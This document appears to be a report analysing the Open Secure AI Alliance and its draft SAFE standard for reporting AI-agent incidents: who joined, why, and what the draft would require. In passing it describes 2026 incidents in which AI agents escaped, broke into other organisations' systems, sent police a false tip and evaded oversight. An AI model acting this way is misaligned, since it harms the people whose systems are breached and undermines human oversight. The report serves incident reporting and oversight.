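Some of the alliance's 122 members belong to other members. Microsoft owns GitHub and IBM owns Red Hat, but all four companies have their own entries. Akrites's June announcement lists "Microsoft and GitHub" as one entry, which gives it 19 founding entries, or 20 founding organisations if the two are counted separately. Poireault puts the number at over 20.

Wiz, a cloud security company that Google agreed to buy in 2025, is a member of the alliance, but Google is not. In August NVIDIA listed Wiz's Atlas, a system of AI agents that searches for flaws in code, among the tools that members had been building. Google therefore has some connection to the alliance's work, but nothing suggests that Wiz's membership would oblige Google to report what its Gemini models do.

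Companies with the same owner can have different security teams and information, so listing them separately isn't necessarily misleading. GitHub, for example, sees attacks on code that developers store there, which Microsoft's cloud staff might never encounter. But anyone citing the number of members as evidence of broad support should probably count Microsoft and IBM once each.

### The absent developers

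The split between open and closed models doesn't explain the four absences very well. The alliance promotes open models and these companies sell closed ones, but OpenAI, Google and Meta have also released open-weight models, as Tech.eu points out. All three also signed the open letter supporting such models that preceded the alliance. The Linux Foundation named Meta as a signatory in July, and TechCrunch reported that OpenAI and Google had signed too.

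According to The Stack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company decided not to join because of concerns about people using open-weight models as weapons. Asked about OpenAI's absence, Weatherford replied that a number of big companies had not signed up, then described the vetting queue without saying that OpenAI was in it.

Several other model developers did join. SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX, was on the July list. It has made its coding agent, Grok Build, open source and plans to release the weights of its Grok models. Mistral was taking part by 4 August, when it released a safety classifier that checks text and images for harmful content. Cohere was on the list by October. Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI, two American start-ups, joined at the launch.

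Amazon and Microsoft have also joined the alliance. They were two of the Frontier Model Forum's six members when it announced its information-sharing agreement in March 2025, so the alliance includes at least some companies that train large models.

The major Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, are also missing from the October list, although The Stack connects the alliance's creation to Moonshot's release of Kimi-K3, an open-weight model close to the frontier. Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to investigate the July break-in. Weatherford's remark about unwelcome countries may help explain the absences, but he named none. Many defenders run Chinese open-weight models, and a pool without those models' developers would depend on users to notice and report problems.

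Many companies that cooperate elsewhere have not joined the alliance. Of the 20 organisations on the Linux Foundation's founding list for Akrites, 11 were not on the alliance's October list, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, both banks, the telecoms companies Ericsson and Vodafone, and three software security vendors. Six of CoSAI's 14 founding sponsors were also missing. A company might support joint work on security but not yet have joined a body that was only three months old.

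The absent developers still work with the Linux Foundation or the alliance's members. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI helped fund a $12.5 million grant for open source security that the Linux Foundation announced in March 2026. Anthropic also runs Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations restricted access to its Mythos models for defensive work. NVIDIA, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation take part in Glasswing, according to IT Brew's *What the latest alliance for open source AI means for cybersecurity*.

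In Glasswing, Anthropic supplies a model and decides who may use it. In Akrites, the developers help to fix other people's code. SAFE, by contrast, would ask developers to explain their own agents' behaviour to companies that buy from or compete with them.

OpenAI has also assembled its own group through a call for coordinated action, issued in August 2026. The call drew more than 130 signatories, slightly more than the number of alliance members in October. A company could sign the call and also join the alliance, so these totals don't measure two separate, rival groups. Signing the call is also a much smaller commitment than lending an engineer to Akrites.

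Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the software company Exabeam, told Muncaster in July that the major frontier developers "need to be at the table". He was talking about the alliance as a whole, but his argument applies more strongly to SAFE. A bank or software company that uses a developer's model can report what the agent did on the company's systems, but it usually can't see how the developer trained the model or whether the same thing has happened to other customers.

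The four could still take part in SAFE. According to Campus Technology, its proposed membership covers model developers, companies deploying AI, enterprise customers, independent researchers, critical infrastructure operators, governments, and providers of cloud services or tools. The draft applies to both proprietary and open systems, and the Linux Foundation has invited the whole security community to comment on it. The alliance and SAFE may end up with quite different members.

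### What members contribute

A company on a membership list may have assigned ten engineers, or an executive may only have approved the use of its logo. Weatherford has cited the number of members as a sign of the alliance's status, but that number also includes any companies that lend only their names.

A better measure is how many members have contributed something specific. In its July and August posts about the alliance, NVIDIA credits 23 organisations, including itself, with particular tools, research or technical work. That is just under a fifth of the October list. The true share may be higher, since NVIDIA presented the August examples as highlights and promised more.

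The contributions range from software tools to threat research. Capital One published VulnHunter, which looks for flaws in code, and Visa contributed a similar system that also helps fix them. Cisco released two small language models that help locate known flaws. Okta was still developing its contribution, a set of examples showing how agents can connect securely to business software. Akamai offered findings from its regular reports on internet threats. Microsoft's contributions included PyRIT, a tool for testing AI systems, which it first released in 2024, more than two years before the alliance existed.

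Old tools can still be useful, and a shared catalogue may help people find them. But a company that open-sources software isn't necessarily willing to discuss its failures. Uber, for example, published key components of its agent monitoring system. Other companies can now build similar monitors, but they learn nothing from the release about what went wrong in Uber's own agent sessions.

The group that wrote the SAFE draft is much smaller than the alliance. The Linux Foundation names only five contributors, though it says other members took part: Cisco (network equipment), CrowdStrike (endpoint security), Hugging Face (model hosting), NVIDIA (chips) and Red Hat (enterprise software). All five were on the July launch list. None is a bank or one of the four absent developers.

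Hugging Face learned in July what a victim needs to hear and how hard it is to reconstruct an agent's actions from the outside. CrowdStrike and Cisco have long handled threat information. The drafters have less experience with the problem OpenAI faced this summer, when it had to search billions of runs and decide which events were worth reporting. This doesn't make the draft wrong, but the developers might well object to parts that the drafters found easy to accept.

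The other 117 members joined an alliance whose stated purpose was to build and share open tools, many of them before SAFE was public, so their membership doesn't show that they support the draft's terms. Some may be enthusiastic about SAFE, but others may have joined because the alliance was defending open-weight models against possible restrictions in Washington, and may have no intention of filing an incident report.

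Akrites membership is better evidence of commitment because signatories promise engineering talent, security expertise and funding in its founding letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*. But the list of names doesn't show how many engineers each company sends. By August, Akrites' chief technology officer, Christopher Robinson, had received thousands of reports of flaws, and he estimated that 30% were duplicates. He didn't tell Poireault how many of the reports came from members.

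Membership lists can also be incomplete. In early September, Athena claimed more than two dozen members on its website but listed 19 partners there, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Some members may have preferred not to appear, perhaps because advertising their access to unfixed flaws would make them targets, or the website may have been out of date.

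## Company statements and surveys: why firms join and why they hold back

GitLab, which makes software for writing and managing code, announced on 19 October 2026 that it had joined the Open Secure AI Alliance. GitLab (2026) argued that AI security is strongest when many defenders can inspect and test it, and that customers should be free to choose between proprietary and open-weight models. The same post describes GitLab's own AI gateway and its controls on agents, and the page ends with an offer of a free trial. (NVIDIA's member list still omitted GitLab six days later, so that list was indeed out of date.)

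Most companies' statements about the alliance are partly a public-spirited argument and partly an advertisement. The stated reasons are well documented. A few companies are fairly open about their commercial interests, but readers usually have to infer these from what the companies sell.

### Stated reasons and commercial interests

The reason stated in NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* is that defenders need AI tools they can inspect, adapt and run on their own machines. NVIDIA sells the chips for those machines, and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that the company benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its hardware. On its website, the Open Secure AI Alliance says the public benefits when many organisations can build on capable models, because companies then compete over chips, applications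 and services as well as models. Many of the alliance's members sell chips, applications or services themselves.

CrowdStrike, which sells software that detects attacks on computers and cloud systems, gives more detail than most companies. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that when it used frontier models to look for software flaws with a generic setup, nearly 80% of the results were false alarms. The rate fell to about 20% when it used its own harness, the software that controls what a model sees and does. The company also trained one of NVIDIA's open models to turn plain-language questions into searches in CrowdStrike's query language. The model wrote valid searches 96% of the time and beat the closed models that CrowdStrike tested.

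These are CrowdStrike's own tests, but they show how its public and commercial reasons overlap. Open models let it adapt AI to its products, keep customers' sensitive data away from outside providers and control costs. It is also developing ways to use open models to detect attacks involving agents. Other companies' reports of agent incidents would presumably help, though CrowdStrike doesn't give this as a reason for joining.

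Other security firms have contributed tools close to what they sell, according to InfoCom's *Η Open Secure AI Alliance θέτει το SAFE σε δημόσια διαβούλευση* (2026). Palo Alto Networks contributed two tools for protecting and monitoring agents. Okta's work on secure connections for agents fits its login and access management business, and Cisco's flaw-finding models fit its security products. A free tool can bring in customers for a paid product, but a company is also likely to contribute what it knows how to build.

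Hugging Face's interests are easy to infer. It hosts open-weight models, so restrictions on them would hurt its business directly, and after the July break-in it needs customers to trust its platform. Its contributions include Safetensors, a file format for model weights that prevents a downloaded file from running hidden code.

Cloud companies can earn money from both open and closed models. CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* reports that the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir have publicly argued that open models will help customers control their AI costs. Amazon has contributed Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, and Cedar, a language for specifying what an agent may do. Companies that build agents with Amazon's tools may well run them on Amazon's cloud, but they may delay running agents at all if they worry about them going rogue.

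Capital One and Visa most likely joined to protect themselves as users of AI, though this is an inference. Their flaw-finding tools are what one would expect from companies mainly concerned with their own systems. A bank that buys an agent would also benefit from learning how the same agent failed elsewhere.

OpenAI and Anthropic earn money by selling access to models that only they control, and Axios reports that both are preparing to sell shares to the public, a time when a damaging incident report could be expensive. In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum describes the kind of disclosure frontier developers prefer, which is voluntary exchanges with governments that may be informal and "shaped by mutual agreement about what is useful to share". Such exchanges let a developer decide what to disclose and when, whereas SAFE would set fixed criteria and deadlines. It seems reasonable to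 infer that some developers stayed out partly to keep that control, but Anthropic's stated reason was the danger of open-weight models being used as weapons.

*FLARE-AI* (2026), a survey of channels for reporting AI flaws, found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models could have the same flaw, and attributed this to competitive incentives. The survey probably missed confidential exchanges like those in the Frontier Model Forum, so it is better evidence about reports from outsiders than about everything developers tell one another.

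### The dispute over open-weight models

The alliance had a political purpose from the start. In July 2026, US lawmakers alarmed by OpenAI's escaped agents proposed requiring a "kill switch" for AI models, and the Trump administration was considering sanctions on Chinese developers of open-weight models. On 24 July, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open models. The letter came four days after reports that the administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (Tom's Hardware).

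NVIDIA launched the alliance three days after the letter. The alliance's founding statement includes a warning to policymakers that "blanket restrictions on open frontier AI systems would weaken defensive capacity". The Linux Foundation gave the letter's case for open weights as its reason for joining, and also asked policymakers not to confuse distillation with theft. Lobbying was therefore a documented motive for both NVIDIA, which founded the alliance, and the Linux Foundation, which now runs it.

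Comparing signatures is the best available test for the other members. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* has 25 signatories, including NVIDIA. Ten of them were in the alliance when it launched, and 15 were on the October list. The signatories missing from that list include the investors Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital and Y Combinator, which had a stake in the policy but probably no security tools to offer.

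The overlap looks weaker from the alliance's side, because 27 of its 37 launch members had not signed the original letter. Some of those 27, including Cisco, signed a later version, which Tech.eu reports had more than 200 signatories. The dispute probably explains why NVIDIA, Hugging Face and a core of early members moved so quickly. It explains less well why later members such as GitLab joined, since GitLab wrote that it did not want to present open and closed models as opposites.

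The dispute also does not explain who stayed out. Tom's Hardware observed that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, which fits the idea that companies favour policies that suit their income. But Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which sells such access, was on the longer list that Microsoft published. OpenAI also releases open-weight models, and signing takes little effort, so its support for the letter may not have been strong.

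The political motive could affect which incidents companies report, and so skew the shared record of which models cause trouble. If an agent running on an open-weight model broke into a hospital, a report about it would strengthen the case for restricting such models. A member that joined to prevent those restrictions would have a reason not to report it, while reports about closed models would help its argument. There is no evidence that any member has behaved this way, and SAFE has not yet collected any reports.

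### Standards ahead of regulation

Critics questioned the alliance's motives as soon as it launched. John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, told Muncaster that many new AI security initiatives were "trying to establish industry standards before governments step in". Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam wanted agreed rules on who is liable when an agent exceeds its scope, which shared tools cannot supply. Gene Moody of the software company Action1 doubted the alliance would have the required impact, because anyone running an open model on their own hardware can remove its safety controls.

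In October, NVIDIA's Mark Weatherford described the alliance's origins much as Strand had, though he was not answering Strand directly. He told the audience in Prague that the White House and legislators were discussing new laws on AI, including open and closed models, and that NVIDIA was trying "to get ahead of the conversation, to bring reality to the conversation". Both men connected the alliance to coming regulation, but Weatherford presented NVIDIA's aim as informing lawmakers and did not say the alliance should replace laws.

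NVIDIA's founding statement supports a narrower version of the charge. In it, NVIDIA opposes broad restrictions on open models, but also asks for clear rules against malicious misuse and does not argue against compulsory incident reporting. Axios reports that the SAFE draft would allow government agencies to take part as "non-controlling observers". Those involved might well choose that arrangement to keep regulators at a distance, or because they sincerely believe that companies would report less if a regulator were in charge.

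Writing the first standard is valuable to a company even if no law follows. NVIDIA publishes NOOA, a framework that makes agents easier to trace and audit, and CrowdStrike sells security monitoring. Both helped write the SAFE draft, and both could benefit if customers came to expect the agent records it calls for. This is an inference about their interests. It doesn't show that they shaped the draft to suit their products, since anyone who has investigated an intrusion would probably ask for the same records.

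### Early access to models

Access to tools is a weak reason to join the alliance, since anyone can download the open ones. Access to restricted models is worth more, and it comes from developers outside the alliance. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the clearest example. CrowdStrike reports that its recent work with frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview and models from an OpenAI access programme, produced more than 2,400 vulnerability findings across 43 products within days. It doesn't say how many were serious.

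A security company could gain a considerable advantage from having such a model a few weeks before its competitors. The developer gains skilled testers and chooses who they are. CrowdStrike therefore has good reason to stay on friendly terms with Anthropic and OpenAI, even while it supports an alliance that promotes open models.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, suggest that a sharing body could tie reporting requirements to the benefits of taking part. SAFE would have to offer something non-members could not get, which is difficult if it publishes its most useful advice. Early warnings, or the chance to question another company's investigators, might be enough.

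### What members of sharing bodies report

*To share or not to share* (Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues, 2019) is one of the few studies of why people share information inside a real sharing body. It predates AI agents and covers MELANI-net, a Swiss national centre where senior security managers from infrastructure companies and the public sector exchange confidential information. Members joined voluntarily and could decide what to share and with whom. In late 2017 the centre's management invited all 424 members to fill in an anonymous questionnaire, and 262 (62%) responded. Some left questions blank, so the main analysis covers 188 people.

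Members approved of sharing more than they practised it. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 4.1 to statements that sharing was useful and reduced risk, but only 2.7 to statements that they frequently shared their own experience, knowledge or documents. When asked how often they commented on threat information that somebody else had shared, members answered on average between "rarely" (less than 10% of the time) and "occasionally" (about 30%).

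Mermoud and colleagues then looked at which beliefs went with more sharing:

- **Reciprocity:** Members who expected others to help them in return shared more often and commented more.
- **Cost:** Members who found sharing slow or laborious did less of both, and the link was especially strong for commenting.
- **Trust:** Members who considered their colleagues' information reliable and useful shared more often, but they did not comment more.
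- **Reputation:** Members who thought sharing would improve their standing in the group did not share or comment noticeably more.
- **Personal reward:** Members who expected money or job security in return shared more often, although few expected either.

In the survey results, "trust" meant confidence in the information members received, and "reputation" meant a member's personal standing, not the harm to a company that admits a failure. The questionnaire also included a statement that colleagues would not take advantage of what a member shared, which is much closer to the worry about rivals. The researchers left it out of the analysis because the answers did not fit well with the other trust questions. None of the listed questions concerned lawsuits or regulators.

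The study is therefore good evidence that reciprocity and effort matter, but weak evidence on fear. It also can't show cause and effect, since people who share a lot may expect help because they have already received it. The 38% who didn't answer the questionnaire may well share less than those who did.

Both of the stronger findings suggest difficulties for SAFE. A frontier developer that runs billions of agent sessions would have far more to report than a bank that runs a few thousand, and might doubt it would get much in return. Reporting on an agent also takes more work than commenting on a message board, because someone has to reconstruct what the agent did and remove private information from the record.

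*Cybersecurity Information Sharing Governance Structures* (2018) covers the fears that the Swiss study left out. This study of sharing bodies found that recipients must be able to rely on the information, and contributors must believe that regulators or plaintiffs won't use it against them, attackers won't obtain it and nobody will publish it to embarrass them. Participants also expected others to contribute roughly as much as they did. The study suggests that if a 2015 US law offering liability protection failed to increase sharing with the government, neglect of public distrust may have been one reason. A safe harbour might help SAFE, but companies could still worry about what their customers would think.

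Giving contributors more control may reduce some of these fears. *SMEs' Confidentiality Concerns for Security Information Sharing* (2020) reports interviews with the security chiefs of seven small and medium-sized firms about an online consent system that let them choose what to share and make it anonymous. The chiefs reported more trust and more willingness to share. This evidence is thin because it comes from seven people describing their intentions, and a frontier developer's incident would be much harder to disguise than a small firm's.

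### Surveys from 2026

The most detailed recent survey, in *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026), covered 18 practitioners at five organisations who regularly produce and share threat information. The paper gives no response rate. Participants could choose several answers from a list or write their own. Seventeen cited the risk of exposing private personal or organisational information. Thirteen had trouble picking out relevant events from noisy logs, ten cited the manual effort of matching events to standard catalogues of attack techniques, and seven cited converting information into different formats.

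Participants still do much of this work by hand. Thirteen relied on manual analysis and 15 on scripts, while only three used language models. Vasan and colleagues found that models caught nearly every identifying detail planted in incident reports when told to put privacy first. But the models were poor at judging which details a recipient needed. Better models have come out since, so redaction may become less work, but 13 of the 18 participants also named data privacy as an obstacle to using AI in their work at all.

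Everyone in this survey already shared information, so their answers can't explain why other companies refuse. The participants also dealt mainly with evidence about attackers. Agent records reveal more about the company itself, so if 17 of 18 participants worry about exposing private information when they share evidence about attackers, we should expect at least as much concern about sharing agent records.

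HiddenLayer, a company that sells protection for AI systems, asked 250 IT and security leaders more directly about AI breaches. It published the results in March, before the summer's incidents (HiddenLayer, 2026). The company reports that 85% supported mandatory breach disclosure, yet 53% admitted withholding a breach report for fear of backlash. It also reports that 31% did not know whether their organisation had suffered an AI security breach in the past year.

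There is reason to be cautious about the 53% figure. HiddenLayer's announcement doesn't include the response rate or question wording, or make clear whether respondents had withheld reports from regulators, customers or their own managers. It also wrongly describes 31% as "over a third". HiddenLayer benefits when companies worry about hidden breaches. Still, people have little reason to say they withheld a report if they didn't, and the gap between approval and behaviour resembles the one in Switzerland.

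The two positions may be consistent, although HiddenLayer calls them hypocritical. A company that reports alone takes all the embarrassment, whereas under a mandatory rule its competitors would have to report too. Many security leaders may sincerely want such a rule because it would make reporting less damaging. If so, a voluntary scheme such as SAFE would give them less of what they want than its supporters assume.

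Experts also support sharing in principle. Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 specialists and held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored possible priorities for AI security. Information and incident sharing ranked second in importance but sixth in cost-effectiveness, which accounts for difficulty and how much others are already doing. The chapter on sharing discusses competition law, liability and contracts as barriers, and says participants should be confident that they won't face disproportionate legal, reputational or competitive harm. That list is based on the authors' expertise rather than a count of survey answers. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, whose misconfigured test environment contributed to several of this year's incidents, so they have an unusually direct interest in how companies report incidents.

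Pustozerova and colleagues add that firms hold back for fear of exposing intellectual property, and compare this with the gaps in verification under the Biological Weapons Convention. Their more hopeful example is European aviation, where reporting is mandatory but non-punitive and identifying details are removed.

Specialists disagree about whether reporting AI incidents increases a company's legal risk. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer thinks reporting could lead to litigation. A representative of the Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, argues that a well-designed system lowers the risk, because companies in court have to show that they acted reasonably. Both could be right, since a record of prompt reports and fixes would help a company show this, but three reports of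 the same failure would help a plaintiff argue the opposite.

### "Very little pushback"

All this seems to conflict with what NVIDIA heard in August. Julien Soriano, the company's deputy head of security, told Axios there had been "very little pushback" on SAFE and that people wanted to share. He may have described those conversations accurately, but the draft had only just come out, and companies that dislike a voluntary scheme can stay away without objecting. The people most likely to talk to him were also fellow security professionals, who may like the idea more than their companies' lawyers do.

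The surveys also suggest that low opposition to sharing does not reliably predict reporting. The Swiss managers rated sharing highly but did it fairly seldom, and most of HiddenLayer's respondents supported disclosure even though many had withheld a report. A company could truthfully tell Soriano that it welcomes SAFE, comment helpfully on the draft and then never file anything.

Stated reasons for holding back deserve some scepticism as well. Privacy is a respectable reason, and a manager may find it easier to cite than a fear of embarrassment or of helping a competitor. Often the reasons are mixed, since the same agent record can contain a customer's data and proof of the company's mistake. Removing the customer's data would address the privacy concern but still expose the mistake. The companies that helped draft SAFE could provide better evidence than any survey by filing the first reports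 about their own agents.

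## Founding documents: what members must report, to whom and by when

A company preparing the first SAFE report would have to start by deciding whether the event counted. According to Axios, members would agree to report an incident if an AI system did any of the following:

- got into or exploited another organisation's system without authorisation
- breached confidential information
- kept probing a system in real use after its operator suspected that the activity was unauthorised

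The Hugging Face break-in and the Medicare portal case were both plainly unauthorised access. The Medicare case was probably also a breach of confidential information, because the agent retrieved data that was not public.

Some of the other 2026 cases are harder to classify. The Anthropic model that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder used the force's website, and filling in a public form is not obviously unauthorised access. OpenAI's agents posting on a German wiki may not be either, if anyone was free to edit it. OpenAI's own disclosure framework is broader and covers models that coordinate with one another or evade oversight, whether or not they enter anyone else's system. A company could therefore comply fully with the SAFE draft without reporting behaviour that alarmed its own staff.

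Near misses might fill some of that gap. According to Axios, members would have to report "certain near misses", but neither Axios nor the Linux Foundation lists them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a broader definition, counting any event that caused harm or could have caused it as an incident. The paper doesn't suggest that anyone could apply this definition as it stands. Applied literally, it might cover every login attempt that a firewall blocked.

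The rule about continued probing is narrower and easier to apply. It applies even if the agent fails, so it already covers one kind of near miss. But it depends on what the operator suspected, so a company that never looks at its logs will have nothing to report. The drafters presumably didn't intend to reward poor monitoring, and a duty to monitor would help.

According to the draft quoted by Axios, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A model's belief that its environment was simulated may help explain an incident, but the member must still report it. The rule directly addresses the events of the summer, since many of the year's most serious incidents began in tests and might have gone unreported if a mistaken belief were an excuse. An exception for innocent mistakes would also leave the developer to judge its own case, because usually only the developer can read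 the reasoning text that shows what a model believed.

### What members would keep, and who would see it

After an incident, members would preserve the agent record. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026), this could include prompts, tool calls, the versions of the model and its safeguards, the configuration, the outside components the system relied on, any approvals people gave, and a complete timeline. The version numbers matter because developers update their models often, so an investigator who reruns a task a month later may be testing a different model. The approvals show whether a person agreed to a step or the agent took it alone.

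The draft also includes questions for reviewing an incident, such as whether a cloud, testing, data or tool supplier had undone a protection the member was relying on. Anthropic would have had to answer yes about Irregular, which also ran the tests behind Meta's and Google's incidents. If all these companies had been filing confidential reports, SAFE's analysts could have noticed that the same supplier kept appearing, perhaps before any of the developers did. This is probably the best argument for pooling reports, since no single company can see such a pattern in its own logs.

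TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines*, an unsigned newsletter article, counts nine categories of evidence in the draft and objects to having such a list at all. It argues that if an event leaves none of the listed evidence, the event doesn't exist as far as the institution is concerned. This seems overstated, since a victim can still complain. But some customers have agreements under which their AI developer stores nothing, so if one of their agents went wrong, there might be little evidence for anyone to send.

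Members would send SAFE a confidential report, but it isn't clear how much of the evidence they had preserved would go with it. Justin Boitano's comparison with flight recorders suggests that NVIDIA wants outside experts to see much of that evidence. A company's lawyers would want to know who those experts were, and especially whether any worked for a competitor. The Linux Foundation proposes independent governance, but that doesn't settle who would read the files.

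### The timetable, with an invented incident

Suppose that Alder, an invented company that sells bookkeeping software, sets an agent to look for flaws in a test copy of its own program. Somebody has left a real password in the test copy's settings. The agent uses it to log in to a server owned by Birch, an invented payments company, and downloads the bank details of 300 of Alder's customers. The agent's reasoning text shows that it mistook Birch's server for part of the exercise. Alder's staff notice at 10 a.m. on Thursday 4 March 2027 and stop the agent.

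Alder would have to report this as unauthorised access and as a breach of confidential information, whatever the agent believed. The table combines the deadlines given by Axios and Cybersecurity Dive, on the assumption that they run from when Alder's staff notice the incident.

| What Alder must do | Deadline in the draft | Alder's deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the affected organisation (Birch) | As soon as possible | Thursday 4 March |
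| Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data | 72 hours | Sunday 7 March, 10 a.m. |
| Send SAFE an initial confidential report | Four business days | Wednesday 10 March |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate | 30 days | Saturday 3 April |
| Give an update on repairs | 90 days | Wednesday 2 June |

Alder would phone Birch that morning so that Birch could disable the password and check what else the agent had touched. Alder would then notify the 300 customers before SAFE, because the customers' 72-hour deadline includes the weekend and SAFE's deadline of four business days doesn't. This order makes sense because customers may need to watch their bank accounts, while SAFE only needs to learn from the case.

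The report to SAFE on the following Wednesday could be quite thin, because Alder would know by then what the agent had taken, but perhaps not how the password got into the test copy. The public report, due in April unless Alder had grounds to delay it, would contain more. The draft, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, makes publication "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". Alder might reasonably wait if the police asked it to, or if Birch had not yet closed the hole. But a company that disliked the publicity could probably find a legal constraint too, and it isn't clear who would check.

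SAFE would look for similar cases. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review, the draft's possible recommendations for agents that accidentally reach real systems include blocking all outgoing connections unless someone has approved them, giving the agent a list of permitted targets, getting an independent check that the test environment is isolated, monitoring the agent's actions in real time, and stopping it automatically when its permitted scope is uncertain. Blocking outgoing connections would have been enough to keep Alder's agent away from Birch.

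SAFE could also publish a reusable test. In this case it might be a small program that tries to contact an outside server from inside the test environment and warns staff if it succeeds. Other companies could run it before starting their own agents, even if they used different models and tools.

If Birch's server had rejected the password, the agent would have gained no access and taken no data. Alder would have to report the attempt only if it was among SAFE's chosen near misses, or if the agent had kept trying after Alder's staff became suspicious. Other companies could still learn almost the same lesson from it.

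Alder's staff understood within minutes what had happened, so its case is easy in that respect. OpenAI had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August. If the reporting deadlines had run from that day, OpenAI would have had to send SAFE a confidential report by 18 August and publish a preliminary one by 11 September. It actually wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, and the Australian government told the public two weeks later.

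OpenAI might reply that the reporting period should start later. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*, its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, said in October that OpenAI contacts an affected organisation immediately once it is confident that it has identified an incident. Singapore had asked the large AI companies to share details at once. Lehane did not commit to a fixed deadline, and he acknowledged that OpenAI should have been much quicker in the Australian case. He said the review that uncovered that case had involved 50 petabytes of data, with AI selecting material for people to examine.

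Lehane also said that some governments want a company to investigate thoroughly before contacting them, while others want to know straight away. SAFE's timetable handles this difficulty fairly well because it separates a quick warning from a fuller account later. But if the deadlines run only from when a company feels confident that an alert is an incident, a slow investigation delays them all. A time limit for making that decision would prevent this, but the timetable that Axios and Cybersecurity Dive describe doesn't include one.

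Lehane said that OpenAI lets organisations affected by incidents found in its review decide whether to be named, and publishes a general account if they decline. SAFE would need a similar rule for its public report, since Birch might not want to disclose that a stray password opened its server.

### Still a draft

None of these duties is binding yet. The drafters are taking comments on GitHub, a site for sharing and revising code, where anyone can object or suggest new wording. In an August essay, the former United Nations official Gabriel Accascina refers to a pilot phase, so the drafters seem to intend one. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a revised text, a pilot or a first report.

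Enforcement is also unsettled. The Linux Foundation describes SAFE as a way to learn from incidents rather than to assign blame or enforce rules, and mentions no penalty for missing a deadline. Expulsion would be the obvious sanction, but SAFE might be reluctant to expel a large developer whose reports it badly wanted.

### What other bodies ask of their members

The Frontier Model Forum has not published the text of its March 2025 agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether members must share anything or how quickly. The agreement has no separate category for incidents, though an agent incident could count as a vulnerability or a threat. A developer could also use the agreement to tell its rivals about a worrying capability before any model had used it. SAFE would miss such a capability because its process begins after an incident or near miss.

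The Frontier Model Forum's May brief also gives examples of what a developer might voluntarily report to a government, such as a new capability or early findings from red-teaming, in which staff attack their own model to look for weaknesses. A government that wanted to hear about every serious incident would need more than voluntary reports.

MITRE's exchange is the most open to contributors because anyone can submit an incident. Its anonymity protects the company that reported, but it may leave readers with nobody to ask about the incident.

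At Akrites, secrecy about a flaw ends when the open source project publishes its fix, because anyone can then read it. Akrites can easily check whether members have provided the engineers and fees they owe. A duty to report flaws would be harder to enforce, because Akrites can't count the flaws a member has kept to itself. The US government is also planning a clearing house for software flaws, called Gold Eagle, which it announced in July, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

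Six countries and ten companies made the newest promise when they signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines. The Call is vague, but it is interesting because OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, and neither was on the Open Secure AI Alliance's October list. Google and Meta did not sign the Call.

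| Body | What participants share | Who sees it | Is sharing compulsory? | What happens to a silent member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE (draft) | Incidents, certain near misses and updates on repairs | Affected organisations, exposed customers and SAFE; the public when appropriate | Yes for members, but joining is voluntary | No announced penalty |
| Frontier Model Forum | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | Member companies | Unknown, because the text is unpublished | Unknown |
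| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | AI incidents, anonymised | Trusted contributors | No | It may not receive the data |
| Akrites | Flaws in open source software | The response team and maintainers; the public once a fix is out | Engineers and fees are; no announced duty to report flaws | No announced penalty |
| Paris Call | Alerts about serious incidents | No recipients reported | Signatories made a promise without deadlines | No reported penalty |

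As far as outsiders can tell, a company faces few consequences for not reporting under any of these arrangements. Only MITRE's offers a visible incentive to report, by giving data to contributors. SAFE has by far the most detailed duties, but it is the only one of the five that nobody has adopted yet.

These arrangements are all for organisations. Outside researchers who find a flaw have separate routes, such as FLARE-AI. The MIT AI Risk Initiative presents it as an answer to a system in which researchers must report a flaw that affects several developers to each one separately.

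### The comparison with aviation

Accascina, who is also a commercial pilot, has used NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), the model for SAFE. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, he describes how he once flew through a corner of the controlled airspace around a busy airport. He thought he had permission to enter because another radio call had covered part of the controller's instruction to stay out. Nobody was hurt, but the same confusion could have been dangerous on another day.

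Accascina sent his report to NASA, which can't punish pilots, rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can. According to TinyFish, NASA removes the identifying details before anyone else sees a report, and returns the strip bearing the pilot's name as proof of filing. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can avoid an FAA penalty. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or repeat offenders. NASA publishes its database and a safety bulletin. TinyFish reports that the system has collected more than a million reports without ever exposing a reporter's identity.

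SAFE would reproduce only part of this, because it has no counterpart to the penalty waiver. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft as stating that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". The law might be able to protect such reports, but the draft alone can't, because a private body has no authority to waive a regulator's fines.

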